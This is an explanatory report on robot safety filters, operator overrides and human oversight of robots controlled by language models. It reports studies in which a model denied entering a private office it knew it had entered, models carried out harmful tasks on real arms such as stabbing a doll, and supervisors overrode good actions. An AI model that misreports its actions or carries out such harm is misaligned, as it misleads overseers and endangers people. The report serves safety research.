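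Totsila, Donoso Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Bimanual Teleoperation with Language-Guided Collision Avoidance*, tried to measure how many collisions their software had prevented. Five volunteers directed a two-armed robot in a cluttered space and told it aloud which objects to avoid. The robot hit nothing. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands with collision avoidance switched off, and the robot collided in four of the five replays. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because a person controlling the robot without the software might have seen the gap closing and steered away.

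### A command that reached inside an obstacle

In a test described in *From Perception to Assistance* (Da Silva, Godoy and colleagues, 2026), an operator controlled the arm of a four-legged robot by moving their own arm in front of a camera. The operator deliberately swept the robot's arm towards traffic cones around an industrial panel. The commanded position reached 6 cm inside a cone, but the robot's wrist stayed at least 19 cm away and its hand at least 18 cm away. The arm continued to follow the sideways part of the command.

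The researchers measured these distances from reference points within the wrist and hand, so the gap between the surfaces was smaller. The controller also had no strict limit on distance. It compared 400 possible movements at a time and gave more weight to those with a lower total penalty, which rose when the arm came near an obstacle or strayed from the command. This worked with the cones, but unlike a strict limit, a penalty can be outweighed by other goals.

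In a second test, an operator used the arm to turn a valve and to move a power drill. A separate function could pull the arm gently towards the target during the last 40 cm. Any contact with the surrounding structure counted as a failure.

| Assistance | Turning the valve | Moving the drill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Collision avoidance only | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Guidance towards the target only | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
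| Both | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Robot approaches and grasps by itself | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

With collision avoidance alone, the arm never hit the structure, but the operator often could not line up the gripper. Guidance alone prevented most of the missed grasps but not contact with the structure. These results suggest that collision avoidance can make a job safe without making it much easier to finish. Only two people took part, so the results are weak evidence of how other operators would do.

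### Assistance that adds its own steering

Software that pulls a robot arm towards a target is a form of shared autonomy, in which the robot's movement combines the operator's command with the software's. Combining two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If the operator steers to the left of a post and the software steers to the right, averaging their commands sends the arm straight into the post.

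Guler and colleagues tested such combinations with ten people, who used virtual reality controllers to direct a simulated arm as it put three cubes in a basket. The software either ignored obstacles, penalized closeness to them, or enforced a control barrier function. Participants tried each version with and without shared autonomy, five times per mode.

Adding shared autonomy increased collisions in the version that ignored obstacles and in the one that used a cost function. Among the shared-autonomy modes, the barrier function reduced collisions, but the barrier without shared autonomy had the lowest raw count. The study had only ten participants, and Guler and colleagues do not claim that the differences in collisions between pairs of modes were statistically significant. Participants' preferences were split between no assistance and shared autonomy with the barrier.

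A barrier function did not prevent all collisions, even in simulation. When the arm followed a preset path designed to clip the edges of a shelf-like frame, with no person involved, it averaged 44 collisions without obstacle avoidance, 19 with the cost and 17 with the barrier. Among slowly moving obstacles, it averaged slightly more collisions with the barrier than with the cost (2.05 against 1.55), but the contacts were shorter and shallower. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining contacts to the software updating in steps and solving the rule only approximately. Their filter also did not account for how fast the obstacles were moving.

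### A closest distance that proves little

*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of shared autonomy on a real four-legged robot. Ten people each guided the robot among ten cylinders five times: twice manually, twice with assistance, and once with added ropes that its laser scanner could not detect. The robot hit nothing in any of the 50 trials.

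The study found no statistically significant improvement in safety with assistance. The robot's closest distance to the centre of an obstacle averaged 0.44 m with assistance and 0.45 m without. The closest it came in any trial was 0.25 m with assistance and 0.16 m without, but this is weak evidence of a safety gain because each figure comes from a single moment in a single trial. A typical error in the robot's estimated heading could also shift the estimated position of an obstacle 5 m away by about 0.15 m, which is more than the difference between the two figures.

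Both averages were below the 0.5 m that the software was meant to maintain. The software applied a penalty for going below this distance but did not rule it out, and it contributed only 30% of the steering command. Its share fell to 10% whenever the operator moved the joystick, so it had the least influence when an operator was steering towards an obstacle.

The operators stood beside the course with a clear view, and nobody crashed under manual control, so there was little room for improvement. A filter might help operators more when they see only through the robot's cameras.

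Assistance did reduce the operators' work. They moved the joystick for 42% of the trial instead of 88%, and their average control effort fell by 51%. This could leave them with more attention for the surroundings. But someone who steers for less than half the time is partly a supervisor, and may become less attentive, as supervisors do.

### A control handle that pushes back

A filter can also warn the operator without changing the robot's movement. Under haptic guidance, motors in the control handle push the operator's hand away from danger or towards a safe path. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, calculate the same corrected command as an ordinary filter would, then turn its difference from the operator's command into a force:

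F = k(u_safe − u_operator)

The constant k sets the strength of the force. The robot still carries out u_operator, so an operator who resists the force can fly a drone into a wall.

In *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026) tested guidance of this kind with 20 people. The task resembled the fairground game of moving a ring along a bent wire without touching it. Participants moved a simulated surgical instrument with a handle that could pull them back towards the wire's centre.

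In one mode, the force rose in proportion to the distance from the centre. In a progressive mode, the force was weaker close to the wire and rose more steeply further out, but reached the same maximum of about 1.2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 120 g object. Everyone also did the task without guidance.

| Guidance | Average contacts with the wire | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.85 | 96 s |
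| Proportional | 20.90 | 75 s |
| Progressive | 24.35 | 84 s |

Proportional guidance reduced contacts by 34% and time by 22%, and both differences were statistically significant. The researchers had expected progressive guidance to help too, but its improvements were not significant. Ratings for workload, sense of control and satisfaction tended to improve, as they had predicted, but no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

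Participants still touched the wire about 21 times on average with the better mode, because they could override the handle's force. They worked from a flat screen without depth cues, which probably made the force more useful than it would be at a surgeon's three-dimensional console. Following a wire tests precise steering, and Varga and colleagues caution against treating the results as evidence of surgical performance. In a real operation, the software would also need data on where the safe path runs through soft tissue that moves and differs between patients.

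### Obstacles missing from the map

In the experiment by Sambhus and colleagues, the robot's scanner could not detect the ropes, so the software could not avoid them. The operators saw the ropes and steered clear of them. Human oversight made up for the software's limitation here only because the operators were not relying on the same scanner.

A map can also be out of date. The robot that da Silva and colleagues used adjusted its movements 50 times a second but refreshed its obstacle map only twice a second. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.8 m between updates, so the delay would be serious near people, although it matters little among traffic cones.

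Some filters ignore certain obstacles or parts of the robot by design. Totsila and colleagues' system avoids only the objects the operator has named, and its single head-mounted camera may not see all of an object. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a method that protects only the working end of the arm, so the elbow could still hit an obstacle that the gripper steers around.

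### Harm without a collision

A robot can do damage without hitting anything. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the example of an operator who grips an open bag of sweets by its base and pulls up sharply, spilling them over the table. A filter that checked only distances would allow the pull. The researchers built a filter specifically to prevent spills. It blocked the upward pull, and when the operator moved the bag from side to side, it slowed the movement just enough to keep the sweets inside. The filter would need further work to prevent other kinds of harm.

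Some tasks require contact, so the filter has to distinguish the right object from the wrong one. The humanoid in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* had to operate one switch without touching the one beside it. In each of 12 attempts, the operator used the target switch and then deliberately moved towards the other. The filter changed the operator's commands in about 8% of control cycles in one layout and 27% in another. Two attempts were not completed, both in a round where the target changed partway through.

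If the operator selects the wrong switch, the filter will let the robot's hand reach it, because the danger depends on which circuit the operator intends to change, not on the switch's shape.

### When the model of the robot is wrong

A filter predicts how the robot will respond to each command, and the prediction can be wrong even if the map is perfect. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a humanoid whose hands followed circular paths that would have made them hit its torso. They made its body parts 20% heavier than the filter's model assumed. A standard control barrier function then prevented only about half of the collisions, and changing α did not help.

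To remedy this, they added a safety term. In the wall example, the maximum approach speed becomes αh − 1/ε, where a smaller ε makes the filter more cautious. With ε at 10, the maximum falls by 0.1 m/s at every distance, and the robot stops 0.15 m from the wall instead of 0.1 m. The robot can exceed its commanded speed by up to 0.1 m/s without crossing the original margin.

With cautious settings, this version prevented every collision in the simulation. Collisions returned when the researchers increased ε. They also returned when α reached 35 per second, because the corrected commands became jerky near the limit. Model errors are normal on real machines too. The humanoid in the team's physical tests weighed 102 kg but was modeled at 96 kg, and picking up a heavy tool would widen such a gap.

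Several limits can also conflict, for example if the only way to avoid a shelf is to bend a joint too far. The filter then has no permitted command. Designers can let it break a limit slightly in exchange for a penalty, as Sambhus and colleagues did, but then it no longer guarantees that the robot stays within the limits. When they kept the limits strict in simulations, the software failed to find a command that met them in about 60% of steps once the robot was inside the safety margin, and sent its last attempt anyway.

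### Should a person be able to override the filter?

A filter without an override protects people from the operator's mistakes, but the operator cannot correct it when it wrongly blocks a movement, which can halt useful work. In one of the electrical switching tests, the filter's geometry check rejected the situation for 3,069 control cycles, and the arm held still until the operator requested a manual return. Da Silva and colleagues had to keep removing the target object from the obstacle map, or the arm would not have approached the valve it was supposed to turn. If that step fails, the operator can easily see the problem.

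Letting the operator override the filter could also prevent an injury. If a gripper has pinned someone's arm and can only release it by moving close to a shelf, a filter that treats every obstacle alike would block that movement to protect the shelf, leaving the person trapped.

The main argument against letting operators override the collision filter is that they may be confident but wrong. A remote operator has a narrow and possibly delayed view, and may overrule the filter because the camera does not show the obstacle. For this reason, *SPARK* (2025), a set of software tools for safe robot control, gives collision avoidance priority over the operator. In one test, a person reached for the same object as a remotely controlled humanoid, and the robot avoided the person instead of following the command.

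Using an override can also become a habit, as bypassing gate switches has in some factories. Personal settings carry a similar risk. In a drone test by Zhang and Tron, the operator asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third. Turning off the push may suit an operator who knows the course well, but it also removes the warning they would need if they misjudged the distance.

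Better filters might reduce the demand for an override. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) compared two filters in a realistic car-racing simulator. One made small, smooth corrections early, while the other, a conventional filter, tended to intervene abruptly at the last moment. Drivers felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied with the smoother filter, which was no less robust. Some of the frustration that leads people to switch a filter off may therefore come from how it intervenes.

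An override is easiest to justify when the robot has stopped, nobody is within its reach, and the operator has had time to look from more than one angle. It is hardest to justify when the robot is moving quickly near people, because the operator has little time to establish that the filter is wrongly blocking a movement. Freeing a trapped person can justify an override even though that person is within reach, but the override should then allow only slow movement, preferably with someone on the spot to guide it.

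An override for the collision-blocking software could be modelled on manual mode in factory robots. The operator could select it deliberately, hold a switch to keep it active, and suspend the limit for one obstacle while the others remain in force. The speed cap would need to be lower than in a factory because the operator is further away. With a signal round trip of 0.3 seconds and a reaction time of one second, a robot moving at the factory limit of 0.25 m/s would travel about 33 cm before a stop command arrived. At 0.05 m/s, it would travel 6.5 cm.

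Overriding a filter to make a robot move also differs from overriding it to make the robot stop. Near a fixed obstacle, an operator's command to stop rarely conflicts with the filter, because h does not change while the robot stands still. But if a person walks towards the robot, h shrinks even though the robot is not moving, and the filter's rule may require the robot to back away. The filter could then move an arm that the operator has told to stay still, perhaps towards someone its sensors have missed. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors without going through the filter would prevent this.

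## Chat models steering a robot dog and a drone, with people ready to stop them

A robot can take commands from a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, as well as from a person. Since 2025, Anthropic, the US company that makes the chat model Claude, has let such models control robot dogs, simulated arms and a drone. Its accounts include several moments when somebody had to step in.

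### How a language model drives a robot

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models steer a four-legged robot. The model receives a picture from the robot's forward-facing camera and replies with a velocity command, which sets how fast the robot should walk forwards, step sideways and turn. A separate controller, which runs much faster than the model and was already trained to walk, converts the command into movements of the robot's twelve leg joints. The model then receives another picture and issues its next command.

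Alternatively, the model can write a program that reads the sensors and steers the robot. Drone-Bench, a test of how well models can fly a drone, uses this method. One of its developers explained in a LessWrong discussion, *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, that having the model choose each step separately made the drone far too slow to follow anyone, and that models were bad at flying this way.

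The fast controller is necessary because a legged robot falls over without constant correction. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one in real time requires a command about every 12 milliseconds. The language models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. To test balance, the researchers had to pause the simulation while each model generated its next command.

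Turns took longer when the model had to interpret pictures or reason at length. The delays below are rough figures from the researchers' logs. The last column shows how far a robot would travel during each delay if it kept walking at 0.5 m/s.

| Type of turn | Typical delay | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no extended reasoning | 2 to 8 s | 1 to 4 m |
| One or two pictures, no extended reasoning | 5 to 15 s | 2.5 to 7.5 m |
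| High reasoning setting (Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7) | 15 to 60 s | 7.5 to 30 m |

A person who takes one second to react is much faster than any of these. If someone steps in front of the robot, a supervisor may be able to stop it before the model has received the next picture. Engineers can also make each command expire, so that the robot walks for one second and then stands still until the next command arrives. At 0.5 m/s it would cover at most about half a metre per command, and the supervisor could look ahead during each pause.

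### The robot dog that ran at the other team

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. That team controlled its robot with a program that Claude had mostly written. They told the robot to move forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, without realising that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The event's organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it damaged anything.

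All four conditions for a veto held. The people at the table heard the robot coming, and it was obvious that it should not be running at them. The organiser reached it in time, and switching it off ended the danger. The robot's low speed helped, because someone who took a second to react would still have had up to four seconds to reach it, compared with less than 0.7 seconds at 3 m/s.

Anthropic attributes the mistake to the team's arithmetic, so it is not evidence that a language model drove badly. The robot carried a lidar sensor, and an automatic stop at a set distance from any obstacle would have protected the table even if the organiser had been across the room.

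### A glass door, a rubbish bin and a wall

In one of Berman and colleagues' tests, a model had to walk a real robot dog to a table marked with a blue X, about 25 feet (7.6 m) away. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and drove the robot towards the door. Someone stopped the robot before it or the door was damaged, so all four conditions held again, although the researchers do not say how the person stopped it. A person had an advantage over a simple distance limit here. Anyone in the room knew that the table was on the other side, whereas a laser scanner can miss a glass door because much of the laser light passes through the glass.

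The veto came too late in another run, with Claude Opus 4.6 in control. The researchers had drawn a crosshair at the centre of the camera image to help the model steer. The model recognised a small rubbish bin but wrote confidently that it was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair. Anyone relying on that reasoning would have seen no cause for concern. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the team stopped the robot. It is unclear whether the people watching failed to notice the bin, expected the robot to turn, or were slow to act.

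The drone crash comes from *Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Models had to fly a drone through an office, find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs built Drone-Bench from the same task. Claude Fable 5 flew the real drone into a wall it mistook for a doorway. It had built an inaccurate 3D model of the office, which led to errors in its estimate of the drone's position and its choice of route.

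The account mentions no attempt to stop the drone, so we know only that no veto prevented the crash. Someone watching could have seen the wall but may not have known until the last moment that the drone would not turn. A distance sensor that halted the drone near any surface could have prevented the crash, provided it did not rely on the faulty map.

### Why these incidents cannot give a success rate

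People stopped a robot in three of these four incidents, twice before it hit anything. We can infer very little from this about how often people intervene in time. Berman and colleagues could not run many physical trials, because real robots have to do them one after another. Neither they nor Anthropic published a count of dangerous moments. Writers also tend to include the most memorable incidents, so routine stops and minor bumps may be missing.

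The people in the room were also unusually well placed to intervene, because they were running an experiment, expected mistakes, and were watching small robots at close range for a short time. They may have let some mistakes continue to see what the model would do, which would make their reactions look slower than they were.

Even a perfect record in a small trial would be weak evidence that supervisors are reliable. If they stopped a robot in time in ten dangerous situations out of ten, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that they fail less than 1% of the time would take about 300 such situations with no failures.

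### Approving commands in Project Fetch's second phase

By June 2026, the person had less to do. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the robot dog to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved commands and gave permission to start each new task. The model finished four tasks, including connecting to the robot's camera and lidar, in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The same tasks had taken the human teams 181 minutes with Claude and 361 minutes without it. The model could position the robot behind the ball but could not control it well enough to bring the ball back.

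The researcher operated an approval gate but had little time to read the code carefully. The model wrote 1,045 lines of code, and an average run of the five timed tasks lasted just over 12 minutes. Checking every line might have required reading up to 86 lines a minute. Ilie and colleagues do not report how long the researcher spent on each approval or whether the researcher ever refused one.

A reader can learn a lot about a simple movement from a line of code. For example, a command to walk forwards at 0.5 m/s for two seconds should move the robot about a metre. The surrounding code may also show whether there is a speed cap and whether the robot stops if the connection fails.

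But the code doesn't show what is within that metre. The command that sent the first robot towards the table was just as easy to read, and it was dangerous only because of where the robot was. The robot may also not move as commanded, for example if its feet slip or its steering drifts. One of Berman and colleagues' simulated tests added such drift to test whether the models would detect and correct for it.

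Some errors in code are hard to spot even for a careful reader. In the first phase, the team with Claude nearly managed to track the robot's position, but the coordinates came out flipped. A similar mistake in a steering program, perhaps a single minus sign, could send a robot the wrong way.

Approving a program that steers by camera is even harder, because its path depends on pictures the robot has not yet taken. The same team trained its software to recognise green balls, which worked in testing, but the robot had trouble when somebody put the ball on green artificial grass. A reviewer would have had to consider the floor as well as the code to foresee this problem.

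Approval is most useful when it covers a short, bounded movement and the person approving it can see the space around the robot. If each approval allows the robot to travel half a metre, the person only has to check that half a metre is clear. Someone who approves a program that will run for ten minutes is permitting movements that nobody has worked out yet, so they also need a way to interrupt it.

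### When a language model supervises another model

Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. The VLA, MolmoAct, controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. At each step MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could accept it, edit it or replace it with its own.

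Each language model supervised 200 attempts at 40 familiar tasks. Without the VLA, MolmoAct, the best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed only 5.5% of these tasks. All of the models did much better with MolmoAct's help, but substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse as a supervisor than the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It overrode MolmoAct too often, including when accepting the proposal would have succeeded.

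The researchers then gave each language model 36 attempts across three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone. Good supervision could only help, and Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 each achieved more than MolmoAct had. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant portion of the tasks, so its readiness to override MolmoAct was an advantage when the proposals were bad.

The researchers measured deference by counting how often a language model forwarded a proposed movement unchanged. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 deferred more than any other model on the familiar tasks and much less on the new ones. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 deferred at roughly the same rate on both, which suggests that they were not distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Even a tiny edit counted as an override, so some of the recorded overrides may have been harmless.

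### What needless interventions cost

The same supervisor can spoil good work and improve bad work. Suppose, for example, that a supervisor ruins 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescues 50% of those that would have failed.

| Successes per 100 attempts without supervision | Ruined | Rescued | Successes with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 5 | 86 |
| 50 | 5 | 25 | 70 |

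This supervisor improves the result only if the machine alone succeeds less than about 83% of the time. As the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer failures to prevent and more good attempts to spoil, so a supervisor whose judgement stays the same will eventually do more harm than good. The same arithmetic applies to a person who keeps taking the controls from a competent machine.

Unnecessary interventions do less harm when the supervisor can only press stop. The language models in the experiment were replacing movements, and a poor replacement can knock over the plate or leave the gripper out of line for the next step. A stop that lets the robot resume mostly just delays the work. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, and a supervisor stops 90% of the dangerous movements but also 5% of the safe ones. They will press the button about 51 times per 1,000 movements, and only about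 one of those stops will be justified. If each stop lasts five seconds, the total delay is a little over four minutes, which is worth accepting to prevent a serious injury.

However, to everyone else, the supervisor will seem wrong 50 times out of 51. They may start to ignore the stops or try to bypass them, as some factory workers do with gate switches. A supervisor who isn't sure would therefore usually do better to pause the robot than to steer it, if it can pause safely and restart easily. The experiment measured only task success, so it doesn't show how well language models would prevent injuries.

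### Trials with newer models since September 2026

Newer models need less help from a VLA. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra can direct a robot arm by specifying exactly where the gripper should go. It still pauses for seconds between movements. It is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model of its own in case the connection failed.

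In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a named object and put it in the correct container. When Astra controlled the movements directly, it succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes and cost about $5 per attempt. A conventional control program that Astra had written succeeded in 30%. In both cases the robot's existing controller carried out the commands, so any speed or position limits built into it would still have applied.

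Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten simulated household and industrial tasks. The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In every navigation attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. This was a clear improvement on the robot dog and the bin, though in a simulated room. The models were much less reliable at handling objects. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

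Greater skill also makes a harmful instruction more dangerous. In September, the testing group Robocurve told models controlling real robot arms to carry out five hazardous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) reports in *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* that GPT-6 Astra attempted the assigned task in 97% of trials and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. Astra completed the stabbing in 17 of 20 trials. MolmoAct2, a specialised VLA, never refused but completed only 6% of its harmful trials, so its lack of skill prevented harm more often than the other models' refusals did.

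Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) counts only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials and concludes that a model's refusal is a weak physical safety boundary. An operator veto would not have helped, because the operator was asking for harm, so someone else would have needed the power to stop the arm. An ordinary collision filter might also have failed if it treated the doll as an object the arm was supposed to touch.

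Models can also cause harm without a malicious instruction. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in text. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had, so a supervisor who relied on its account would often have been misled. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates do not predict how often models would fail in everyday use.

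### Will better models make oversight look like a cost?

Anthropic and Andon Labs predict that once models become capable and reliable enough, there will be pressure "to treat human oversight as a cost rather than a safeguard". They cite the precedent of AI coding, where people used to approve nearly every action but stopped within a few months.

A simple calculation supports the prediction. Suppose a person needs four seconds to check each movement. If the model takes ten seconds to choose the movement, approval makes the job take 40% longer, which many users would tolerate. If a future model takes half a second, approval makes the job take nine times as long. The delay from oversight is therefore much less noticeable with today's slow models than it would be with faster ones.

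That could change quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot models, reports that relative capability on its index rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the preceding year. Three months is a short period on which to base a forecast, and Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. The number of robots to supervise may also grow. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that language models could take control of existing internet-connected robots through a software update. If so, companies could add AI-driven robots much faster than they could train people to supervise them.

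Uber dropped the second person from its test cars, then reversed that decision after the death in Tempe. This shows that pressure to reduce oversight can take effect before a machine is safe. An accident can make oversight seem worth its cost again, but only after somebody has been hurt.

The threshold in the argument is also the wrong measure for deciding whether to remove the supervisor. A model passes a Drone-Bench task by matching software that people and coding models developed together. Fable 5 did so on average in three of the five tasks, and in four with its best runs. Such a score measures how often the model completes a job, but a company making this decision needs to know how often the model makes a dangerous movement and what would stop it. Two models could each fail 5% of the time, but one might fail by standing still and the other by flying into people, which is much more dangerous.

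Anthropic and Andon Labs assume in their argument that the person being removed is an effective safeguard. Someone who approves code faster than they can read it causes delay but prevents very little, so removing them may reduce safety less than it appears to. Having the model call a person only when it is unsure needs less supervision, but it would miss confident mistakes, such as Fable 5 flying into the wall. Berman and colleagues call for better ways to give models physical access with clear limits, so that a model can move some objects but not others. A company that had tested such limits on its own robots would have a much better reason to reduce supervision than one that had only a high success rate.

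## Robots that ask a person before they act

Limits on what a robot may touch and how fast it may move don't prevent every danger. A robot arm can tilt a kettle the same way over a mug and over somebody's hand. George Pappas, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, uses this example in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) to argue that robots must recognise when their surroundings make a reasonable request dangerous.

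### Why distance and force limits miss the hand

In the harmful pour, the arm may be moving slowly, without pressing on anything, and well away from the person. As with the spilled sweets, a safety filter that checks only distances would allow the movement. An engineer could add a rule against tilting a hot container above a person, but the robot would need to detect that the container is hot and that the shape below it is a hand. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores robot movements against eight families of safety constraint, but it needs additional signals to score spills, heat damage or closeness to people.

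Some hazards can't be detected by measuring distance, speed or force. One task in RoboHarm, a set of tests by Robocurve, asks a robot to pour two containers, one labeled ammonia and the other bleach, into one cup. These chemicals give off toxic gas when mixed, but the robot's movements could be the same as when mixing a drink.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, separate "action safety", which covers physical limits such as collisions and joint angles, from "decision safety", which covers whether an action makes sense in its context. They argue that a robot needs both kinds of safeguard, because a physical filter cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous, and software that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision.

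A person can judge context without a specific rule, for example by seeing the danger when there is steam above the kettle and a child is reaching for the mug. Software can also supply some of this judgement. RoboGuard, a program that checks the plans of robots run by language models, cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, according to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). The case for asking a person is strongest in situations where such a checker gives an uncertain result or that it was never designed to judge, though the robot then has to identify those situations.

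### KnowNo: asking when more than one action survives

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that gives a robot a statistical rule for when to ask a person for help. In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one on it. The robot could move either bowl without hitting anything.

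A language model first writes several possible next actions as multiple-choice options, along with "none of these". It then assigns a probability to each option, and the robot discards every option whose probability is below a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases with known answers to set a cut-off with a known error rate. Developers collect N example scenarios and label the correct option in each. They record p, the score that the model gave to that correct option, and sort the values of 1 − p from smallest to largest. For an acceptable error rate ε, they then calculate:

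k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

The k-th value in the sorted list is q, and the robot keeps any option that scores at least 1 − q.

Suppose the developers have 99 scenarios and accept an error rate of 15%. Then k is 85. If the 85th value is 0.70, the threshold is 0.30. Someone tells the robot to pour the tea when one mug is on the counter and another is in a person's hand. If the model gives the mug on the counter 0.55, the mug in the hand 0.38 and everything else 0.07, two options meet the threshold and the robot asks. If the model gives the mug on the counter 0.91, the robot pours without asking.

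Errors accumulate in a task with several steps. A robot that was right 85% of the time at each of five independent steps would complete all five correctly only 44% of the time. KnowNo avoids this by calibrating on whole tasks, using the lowest score that the correct option received at any step of each task.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots, including a mobile robot in an office kitchen. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the comparison methods to reach the chosen success rate.

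### What KnowNo guarantees

For a new scenario from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the robot keeps the correct option with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the person always chooses correctly when asked, the robot will select the right action at least that often. Ren and colleagues also assume that the language model receives a full text description of the surroundings and that the robot can carry out the action it selects. The guarantee therefore does not cover failures in execution, such as a gripper that slips while the robot is filling the mug.

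The guarantee is an average over scenarios, so a scalded hand and a misplaced spoon each count as one error. If a hand is in the way in 1% of pours, a robot with a 15% error allowance could choose wrongly in all of them and still meet its target.

Developers could calibrate separately on scenes in which someone might get hurt, and demand a much lower error rate there. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, they need at least 99 labelled scenes of this kind, and for 0.1% they need at least 999. With fewer, no cut-off can guarantee that rate, so the robot has to ask every time. That may be acceptable for an infrequent task, such as lifting a kettle twice a day.

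A robot that asks only when its confidence is low will still make confident mistakes without asking, and a hazard it cannot detect will not lower its confidence. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that rewrote their own working instructions to get better at grasping objects in simulation. Seven test episodes were unsafe, and in all seven the first contact was on the rear of the gripper's right finger. That part sits 12 mm below the fingertip when the gripper points straight down, but the agent's tools reported only the position of the tip, so the agent could not have known to ask about the rest of the finger.

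### ThriftyDAgger: asking when the task may fail

A robot can also hand control to a person when it is likely to get stuck. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a method for robots that learn by imitating people, has the robot request a takeover in two kinds of situation.

One reason for a robot to ask a person before it acts is that the situation is unfamiliar. To detect this, researchers train several copies of the robot's control model and compare the movements they propose. The copies tend to agree in situations that resemble their training examples and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so the robot asks a person when the proposed movements differ widely.

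The other is a low chance of success. A separate model estimates Q, roughly the probability that the robot will complete the task if it carries on, with a discount for taking longer. The estimated risk is:

risk = 1 − Q

Developers choose how much of a person's time to use, and the software sets both thresholds accordingly. The person keeps control until the estimated risk has fallen and the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's.

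In one study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the participants' performance at the game by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. This suggests that well-timed requests make it easier for people to do something else, but the study was small, and a person absorbed in a game is not watching for dangers the robot fails to report.

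"Risk" here means the risk of failing at the task. A pour that fills the mug but scalds the hand holding it counts as a success, so Q could be high and the risk low. A robot could instead learn to estimate the probability of injury, but it would need examples, and Kim and colleagues point out that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures. Developers can't collect large numbers of real injuries to train a model, so they would have to rely on simulations, near misses or occasions when a person stepped in.

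### Training an automatic blocker from human vetoes

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested in Atari video games whether a program could learn by trial and error without ever making certain mistakes.

A person watched the program play for about four hours. Whenever it was about to do something forbidden, the person blocked the action and the system substituted a safe one. The researchers recorded which actions the person allowed and blocked, then trained a second program, the blocker, to imitate those decisions. The blocker then took over from the person while the first program continued to learn.

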